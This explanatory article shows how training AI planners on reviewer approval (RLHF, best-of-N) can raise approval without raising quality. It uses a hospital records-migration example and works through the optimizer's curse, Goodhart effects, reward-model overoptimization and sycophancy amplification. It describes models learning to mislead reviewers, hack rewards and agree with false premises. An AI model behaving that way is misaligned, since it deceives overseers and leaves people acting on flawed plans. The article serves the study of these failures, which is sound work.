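# How training AI planners on human approval can produce convincing but flawed plans

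## How a planner is trained on reviewers' judgments

An AI planner is a system, today usually a large language model, that proposes a course of action for people or other systems to carry out. A developer can improve a planner by having reviewers judge its plans before anyone uses them, then adjusting the planner to write more plans like the ones they approve. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of the longer training that language models now go through after they have learned to predict text. RLHF rewards plans that reviewers approve, including some that do not work.

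Suppose a hospital asks a planner how to move its patient records to a new computer system. In outline, one candidate plan is to freeze the old system on Friday night, copy everything across, check that both systems hold the same number of records, and open the new system on Monday. The plan is short and includes a timetable and a check. But if the new system stores allergies in a different format, the copy can lose every allergy while the record counts still match. A reviewer who knew both databases and had a week would probably find this problem, but one with twenty minutes might well miss it, and might even like the plan better because it includes a check.

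### Why reviewers judge plans on paper

In some fields, developers can instead carry out each plan and reward the ones that work. *E2E-REME* (2026) describes a model that repairs faults in microservices, the small programs that together make up a large application. In simulated training, the model writes a repair script, and its reward depends mainly on whether the system recovers.

A hospital can't migrate its records thousands of times to learn which plans lose data. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. Running the experiments is slow and expensive, nobody can build a faithful simulator for a field like medicine, and learning by trial and error in the real world raises ethical concerns, especially early in training when the plans may be bad. The researchers therefore use a grader, which is anything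 that scores outputs during training. Theirs is a language model with a checklist. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) go further in *PaperGym*, claiming that a research plan has no verifiable answer, so reinforcement learning has no reward until someone supplies a critic.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real case to the hospital's. It examines how an AI agent that has harmed a computer system, for instance by posting a confidential file in a public channel, should repair the damage. The researchers had people compare recovery plans written in plain language, because collecting human judgments of complete executions as training data would have cost too much.

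### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer a request in a sensible form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, in which the researchers first trained the language model GPT-3 on contractors' example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the hospital planner, the equivalent would be migration plans written by people who have run migrations.

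The planner then writes several candidate plans for the same request, and reviewers say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, which collects comparisons efficiently because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. People cannot read everything a planner writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings and take the reviewers' place.

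The usual way to fit one rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Each plan gets a score $r$, and the probability that a reviewer prefers plan A to plan B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each plan a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a plan's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. If the model scores the Friday-night plan one point higher, the loss is 0.31 if the reviewer chose that plan and 1.31 if the reviewer chose the other. The higher loss leads to a larger correction.

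Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. As a result, there is no score that means "this plan works". Even if all nine candidates would lose the allergies, one of them still ranks highest.

The comparisons are also noisy. The contractors who trained the model of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reviewers agreed less about recovery plans. When two people rated the same pair, their agreement was 0.15 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (This would be raw agreement of about 58% if reviewers picked each side equally often.) Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real differences in values, such as how much thoroughness to give up for speed. But agreement might be similarly low if reviewers often couldn't tell which plan would succeed, and the kappa figure isn't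 enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Reviewers' judgments were noisy, but across 1,130 pairs they favored recovery plans that were fast and tightly targeted, even if they were somewhat less thorough. If hospital reviewers had the same preference, they would tend to choose the Friday-night copy over two months of running both systems side by side. Still, the preferences contained useful information. Li and colleagues fitted a small reward model to them and used it to pick one plan out of ten, without retraining the planner. When people later compared complete executions, they preferred those guided by the reward model to those of the unaided model an estimated 67% of the time.

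### Training against the score

In the last step of RLHF, the planner writes plans for a large set of requests, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the planner to make high-scoring plans more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a current open training recipe, takes its rewards from an existing public reward model instead of collecting new human judgments, so the people whose preferences shape a planner may never have seen one of its plans.

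Developers rarely maximize the score alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ a plan, $\pi$ the planner in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two planners behave identically, and it grows large when the new planner often writes plans that the old one would almost never have written. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that drift.

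The best possible solution has a simple form: take each plan's probability under the starting model, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two plans that were equally likely at the start and whose scores differ by one point. With $\beta = 1$ the better-scoring plan ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with $\beta = 0.2$ about 148 times. A low $\beta$ therefore means high optimization pressure, that is, a strong push towards high-scoring outputs. (Notation varies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use $\beta$ for the pressure itself, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one.)

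Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty as of 2026. One reason is that it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues note in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The other is that a reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those it was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the penalty as keeping the trained model within the range where the reward is valid.

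The penalty protects against bizarre plans that happen to score well. It protects much less against the Friday-night plan, because an ordinary language model already writes plans like that. The penalty measures distance from the starting planner, and a plan can be very close to it and still lose the allergy information.

### True quality, the reviewer's verdict and the proxy score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities. True quality is how good an output is by the standard people care about, which for the hospital is whether the records arrive intact. The reviewer's verdict is what a person with limited time decides after reading the plan. The proxy score is the number that training raises, here the reward model's output.

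In their programming experiment, a program is truly correct if it passes every test for the problem, 34 on average. The verdict comes from a student who has ten minutes to accept or reject the program. The proxy is whether the program passes the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this proxy because their reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Errors in the reward model are comparatively easy to catch. If a planner learns to write nonsense that the reward model scores highly, the next person to read a plan will reject it. Errors in the reviewers' own judgments are harder to catch, because the reviewers who would have to notice them are the ones making them. A more accurate reward model doesn't help with these errors, because it predicts the reviewers' judgments more closely, including the mistaken ones.

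The gap between reviewers' verdicts and true quality depends on the task and the reviewers. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which hired labelers thought the model's summaries were good but the researchers thought they were rather poor. In response, they gave their own labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and checked their work constantly. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. RLHF can also improve true quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on tasks with a source text, the rate of made-up information was 21% after training, compared with 41% for GPT-3, although this measurement also relied on the contractors' judgments.

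### Measuring acceptance

Three rates describe what reviewers accept. The approval rate is the share of all plans that they accept. The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of flawed plans that they accept. The third rate is the share of accepted plans that are flawed, and it matters most to a hospital about to act on an accepted plan.

Write $f$ for the fraction of plans that are flawed, $a$ for the false acceptance rate and $s$ for the rate at which reviewers accept sound plans. The approval rate is then $fa + (1-f)s$, and the flawed share of accepted plans is

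$$\frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)s}$$

Training can change $f$, $a$ and $s$ at once, so the three rates need not rise or fall together. The counts below are invented, and each row covers 100 plans.

| Planner | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | Approval rate | False acceptance rate | Flawed share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
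| As many flaws, harder to spot | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 72% | 60% | 33% |
| Fewer flaws, harder to spot | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| More flaws, as easy to spot as before | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 50% | 30% | 36% |

A hospital that tracked only approval would be pleased with both planners whose flaws became harder to spot. For the planner with as many flaws as before, a third of approved plans are now flawed, up from a fifth. For the planner with fewer flaws, an approved plan is less likely to be flawed than before, even though the false acceptance rate rose. In the bottom row, reviewers catch flaws at the old rate, but they receive so many more flawed plans that 36% of the plans they approve are flawed.

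The hospital can calculate only the approval rate from its own records. The other two rates require knowing which plans are flawed, and finding that out means carrying out the plans or having experts study them at length, which paper review was meant to avoid.

Training removes the flaws that reviewers notice and can leave the others in place. When reviewers notice a missing backup, plans without one lose comparisons, the reward model gives them lower scores, and the planner stops writing them. When reviewers overlook a bad conversion of the allergy field, the flaw does not lower the plan's score. The step that causes it may even raise the score if it also makes the plan shorter and tidier. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, and Wen and colleagues did find higher false acceptance rates after RLHF on both of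 their tasks. But removing the flaws that reviewers notice is a real gain, and it can also raise the false acceptance rate, because the flaws that remain are the ones reviewers miss. A higher rate alone therefore does not show whether the plans got better or only more convincing.

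## Why the highest-rated plans are overrated

Even if the hospital's reviewers are as likely to score a plan too high as too low, and the planner isn't trying to deceive anyone, the plan with the highest score will on average be worse than its score suggests. The top plan usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the reviewers happened to overestimate it.

### The optimizer's curse

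Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and the client takes the one with the highest estimate. Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so the client should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. The expected shortfall is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

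Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof. Write $\mu$ for an option's true value and $V$ for its estimate, $s$ for the selected option and $b$ for the one that is truly best. Then

$$V_s - \mu_s \;\ge\; V_s - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $s$. The last term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the choice of $b$ doesn't depend on them. The disappointment $V_s - \mu_s$ is therefore at least zero on average.

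The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then likely to win on merit. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the client picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) The curse is also weaker when the estimates share their errors. If the hospital's reviewers are in a generous mood and overrate all ten candidates equally, their mood doesn't affect which one wins. Errors matter when they lift one candidate above the others, as when reviewers miss the allergy problem in the only plan that has it.

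People don't seem to correct for this on their own. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes an experiment in which people read the listings of recently sold houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most, and then estimated its price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with those of people who each priced a single house assigned at random.

### The best of 100 plans

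Developers often apply this kind of selection directly. In best-of-N sampling, the planner writes N plans for the same request and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N increases the optimization pressure without changing the planner, which makes best-of-N a convenient model of what training does.

Let true quality and reviewer error be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and let the score be their sum. The best of 10 plans then has an average score of about 2.18 and an average true quality of about 1.09. For the best of 100, the figures are about 3.55 and 1.77. Half of the winner's score is error in both cases, because quality and error vary equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. With both means at zero, it is

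$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the reviewers' errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of a winning score would be quality.

RLHF has the same effect in this example. The best solution to its penalized objective multiplies each plan's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which here raises average quality and average error by $1/\beta$ each. With $\beta = 1$, the average score rises by 2, but average quality rises by only 1. Halving $\beta$ doubles both gains and the gap between them.

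So selection makes the plans better here. To see how it affects the false acceptance rate, suppose a plan counts as flawed if its true quality is below zero, which is true of half the plans at the start. Suppose also that reviewers accept any plan that scores above 1.19, as a fifth of unselected plans do.

| Plans per request | Average score | Average true quality | Flawed share of chosen plans | Approval rate | False acceptance rate | Flawed share of accepted plans |
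|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 9% | 89% | 68% | 7% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1% |

In this example, exactly $1/(N+1)$ of the chosen plans are flawed. A plan that outscores a fraction $u$ of all plans has probability $1-u$ of being flawed, and the best of $N$ plans outscores $N/(N+1)$ of all plans on average.

As the number of candidate plans (N) grows, the planner's output gets much better, but the false acceptance rate climbs from 4% to almost 100%. A flawed plan can beat 99 others only if the reviewers badly overrate it, so they would accept nearly every flawed plan that wins.

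Although an accepted plan is now less likely to be flawed, the hospital could still be worse off because reviewers accept more flawed plans in total. Out of 1,000 requests with one plan each, they accept 200 plans, 20 of them flawed. With the best of ten, they accept about 893, about 62 of them flawed, because they reject so few plans of any kind. Whether the hospital is worse off overall depends on how much damage a flawed plan does and on what the hospital would have done without an accepted plan.

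The jump in the false acceptance rate also depends on using the same judgments twice, once to select the plan and once to approve it. If new reviewers judged the best of ten plans with the same approval threshold, but their errors were unrelated to the first group's, they would accept only about 7% of the flawed plans instead of 68%. The rate for real reviewers is probably in between, because two people who each have twenty minutes and don't know the old database will tend to miss the same allergy problem.

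Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy for the curse, in which each estimate is combined with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, and the choice is based on the result. In the example, this halves every score. The hospital would then know what to expect from the winning plan, but it would choose the same plan, because the order of the scores stays the same. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. If reviewers judge short plans accurately and long ones erratically, a long plan should need a higher score to win.

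### When harder selection makes plans worse

In the example with normal distributions, more selection pressure always helps on average, but in other cases it may not. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

The optimizer's curse is an example of what they call regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between measure and goal. Among ordinary migration plans, those with more checks might well be safer, but a plan with 400 checks might be impossible to carry out in a weekend.

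Causal Goodhart arises from acting on the measure itself. For example, plans with a rollback section may tend to be good because careful engineers write them. If so, teaching the planner to add a rollback section to every plan would do little to improve the plans. Only adversarial Goodhart involves another agent working against the reviewer, exploiting the measure for its own goals. These effects often occur together.

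Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can optimize a language model against a reward model before results get worse. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced the human reviewers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimized a language model against the proxies using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern they call overoptimization.

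The curves followed simple formulas. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets the later loss, and both differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is not the penalty weight from RLHF. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with N up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparison data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

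The gain in gold score from best-of-N sampling peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Reaching that point takes many samples, because the divergence for best-of-N is only $\log N - (N-1)/N$. If the peak came at N = 100, the gain would not vanish until N reached about 5 million. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point, since each update starts from the model the last one produced. In these experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

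For a hospital, the main limitation is that the gold model stands in for the reviewer. The curves show a proxy diverging from the judgments it was trained on, but they don't measure how far those judgments are from true quality. Gao and colleagues name this second gap as a further source of overoptimization that their setup leaves out, such as when labelers choose options that only appear to match what they want.

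Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits it there too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

### What makes the curve turn down

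Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality that their curves show mainly to the extremal effect. In one of their examples, a proxy trained on data where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under that assumption true quality always rises with the score.

Another possible cause is the occasional enormous error in the score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the score as true quality plus error. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, there are planners with arbitrarily high average scores that barely differ from the starting planner in KL divergence and are no better in true quality. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

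Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, and the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one plan in a billion. A planner that produces them in one plan in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by more than 10 points. Its KL divergence from the old distribution is only about 0.15, because 99% of its plans still come from that distribution. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50. The KL penalty therefore protects well against normal errors but hardly at all against heavy-tailed ones.

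Kwa and colleagues also analyzed keeping only plans that score above a threshold, without any KL penalty. They proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the surviving plans falls back to the average of all plans as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal make the correlation between score and goal negative among the top scores. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, enough optimization raises average quality without bound.

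Their tests suggest that ordinary reward models have light-tailed errors, the safer kind. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify, and a search for extreme scores found only modest ones. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. Heavy tails are also mostly a concern with reward models, because a reviewer who can only accept or reject a plan can't give it an extreme score.

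Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall with reward models of the same general type. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, and they give an example in which dependence alone is enough to cause the fall. In the example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. Reviewers judge very good and very bad plans perfectly, but their errors on middling plans, with quality between −1 and 1, have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are unbiased at every level of quality, and none are heavy-tailed.

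Selection in this example helps and then hurts. The average quality of all plans is 0. Among plans that score above 1, it is about 0.74. Among plans that score above 3, it is only about 0.34, because some 97% of them are middling plans that the reviewers overrated. Truly excellent plans get the scores they deserve, but there are too few of them to compete with lucky middling ones, and as the bar rises further the average goes back to 0. This seems closer to the hospital's problem than heavy tails are. Reviewers can recognize a hopeless plan and perhaps an outstanding one, and still be erratic about plans that look competent. (Shapira and colleagues apply a related idea to sycophancy, where what matters is the covariance between agreement and reward.)

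### Newer tests of the curves

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normal scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

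$$N^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, the turn comes at about 3,000 candidates. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 instead, it comes at about 7. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether best-of-100 is safe. The formula gives only the approximate scale of the turn, but the researchers found real reward-model scores consistent with the theory.

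Their experiments concern problems with checkable answers, but there is reason to expect the same pattern in plans. Any reviewer would reject some flawed plans at once, while others, like the Friday-night copy, have flaws that are almost invisible on paper. The scores of flawed plans could therefore easily vary more than those of sound plans.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible patterns as selection for high proxy scores gets stronger: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper presents a proof that there is at most one turning point, but the theorem seems too broad as stated because it covers any bounded measure of quality. If average quality went up and down several times as the proxy score increased, the curve could have several peaks.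 With a simpler relationship, one would expect a single turning point, which a developer can look for. However, the paper's search method needs examples with both proxy and true scores, and true scores are the harder of the two to obtain for migration plans.

They also recommend softer selection, which picks one of the N candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this idea on models that choose a robot's actions, a task closer to planning than question answering is. As N grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose predicted scores were too high. With 75 candidates, softer selection helped modestly across 60 cases, each repeated ten times, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of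 the robot's constraints.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of standard best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while a method that scores answers pessimistically kept improving.

The largest revision of the original curves concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

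$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further drift from the starting model has no more information to draw on. They tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score that selection could reach followed the predicted curve closely. It did so even when noise had flipped about a third of the labels, although with the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

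These experiments measured the height of the peak, not how steeply quality falls after it, so they refine Gao and colleagues' account of the rise more than of the fall. The results are still discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem with more ratings, because by the rough formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. That gain is again in the gold model's score, so more comparisons do nothing about the flaws that reviewers themselves overlook.

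## How a preference for agreement is amplified by training

In the examples so far, reviewers were as likely to overrate a plan as to underrate it, so their errors would average out if enough of them judged each plan. But adding reviewers doesn't remove an error that most of them share. If reviewers tend to overrate plans that match their own views, a hundred reviewers will overrate those plans about as much as one would, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn the same preference.

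Suppose the hospital's request wrongly states that both record systems store allergies in the same format. One candidate plan relies on this claim and proposes the Friday-night copy. Another corrects the mistake and adds two weeks to convert the field. The first plan shows sycophancy, which means endorsing a person's stated or implied view when it is wrong. Whether training makes such plans more common depends on which kind of plan reviewers tend to prefer and how strongly training acts on that preference.

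### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, then fitted a logistic regression to predict from those features which reply the person had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

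The same researchers then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowd workers without internet access chose between a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception and a reply that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came with no explanation, it scored the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The agreeing replies were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096.

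People also rate agreeable replies higher when the replies are about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back. They also became more convinced they had been right, and often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

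The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking praise. This hardly matters for training, because people comparing the two replies would favor the endorsing one either way.

But agreement is often the correct response. To separate justified from unjustified agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how far the replies agreed with it. They studied hh-rlhf and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' replies, and Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one.

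| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for replies that agree with true claims. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favored agreement most where it was least appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that even warranted agreement could cause trouble, because a model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement in general earns reward and then agree with invalid claims too.

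Ties were common in all three datasets. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. These preferences are mild, and it isn't obvious that they would produce a strongly sycophantic planner.

### How a mild preference grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training turns such a preference into a change in behavior. Take a request with a false premise, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if plan $y$ accepts the premise and 0 if it corrects it. Write $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ for the weight that the best solution to the RLHF objective gives each plan, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ for an average over the starting planner's outputs. The share of plans that accept the premise after training is then $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,w] / \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the share before training,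 $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]$, leaves a covariance:

$$P^*(A=1) - P_{\text{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

Training makes accepting the premise more common exactly when the starting planner's plans that accept it tend to have higher weights than those that don't, whatever the reason. For example, reviewers might not care whether a plan agrees with the brief but prefer a two-day plan to a two-week one. If the two-day plans are the ones that accept the premise, training will favor accepting it.

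Because $A$ takes only two values, the result simplifies. Let $p$ be the share of starting plans that accept the premise, $m_1$ their average weight, and $m_0$ the average weight of the plans that correct it. The new share is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

If 30% of plans accept the premise at the start, and the average weight is 1.5 for those plans and 1.0 for the rest, the share that accepts it rises to 0.45/1.15, or about 39%.

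A small bias is enough to produce an average weight of 1.5. If all accepting plans have one score and all correcting plans another, the scores need to differ by only 0.41 points when $\beta = 1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model learns this gap when reviewers prefer the accepting plan 60% of the time, which is close to the 59% in two of the datasets above. With a lower $\beta$, the same gap has a larger effect.

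| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Relative weight of accepting plans | New share, from 30% | New share, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 49% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% | 37% |

So a 60–40 preference among reviewers can produce a planner that accepts the false premise 96% of the time. The last column shows how a well-informed starting planner protects against this. If it almost never accepts the premise, training has little to amplify, unless the pressure is very high.

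Real scores vary within each group, and the highest scores dominate the group's average weight. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which this reverses the direction of the effect. Suppose every accepting plan scores 1, while nine in ten correcting plans score 0 and the tenth, which explains the problem unusually well, scores 5. Under very weak pressure ($\beta = 10$), the average weights are 1.11 for accepting and 1.06 for correcting, so accepting becomes slightly more common. Under stronger pressure ($\beta = 1$), they are 2.7 and 15.7, so the excellent corrections make correcting more common instead. A few exceptionally persuasive plans that accept the mistake could equally make accepting more common.

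Best-of-N selection works similarly, but it weights each plan by its rank among the starting planner's outputs rather than by its score.

### How reviewers' bias enters the reward

Only mixed pairs, in which one plan accepts the premise and the other corrects it, can teach the reward model how the two groups compare. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias in these pairs by the average log-odds that a reviewer picks the accepting plan:

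$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a randomly chosen accepting plan and $y_0$ a randomly chosen correcting one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two plans' scores. If the model fits the reviewers' choices exactly, $B$ therefore equals the gap between the two groups' average scores. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as $B$ is positive and large enough compared with the model's error on mixed pairs.

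$B$ can be negative even when reviewers usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten accepting plans beat a correcting plan 60% of the time, while the tenth is so foolish that it wins only 1% of the time. Reviewers then pick the accepting plan in 54% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is about −0.09, because the log-odds of a near-certain loss are large and negative. Training can still make accepting plans more common, because the average score determines the direction of change only under weak pressure. With $\beta = 1$, the accepting plans have an average weight of 1.35 against 1 for the correcting ones, so training mostly discards the foolish plans and makes the other accepting plans more common.

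This bias favors whichever view the request expresses, unlike an ordinary political or professional leaning. So a dataset with equal numbers of requests from each side of a question can still train a reward model to score agreement highly.

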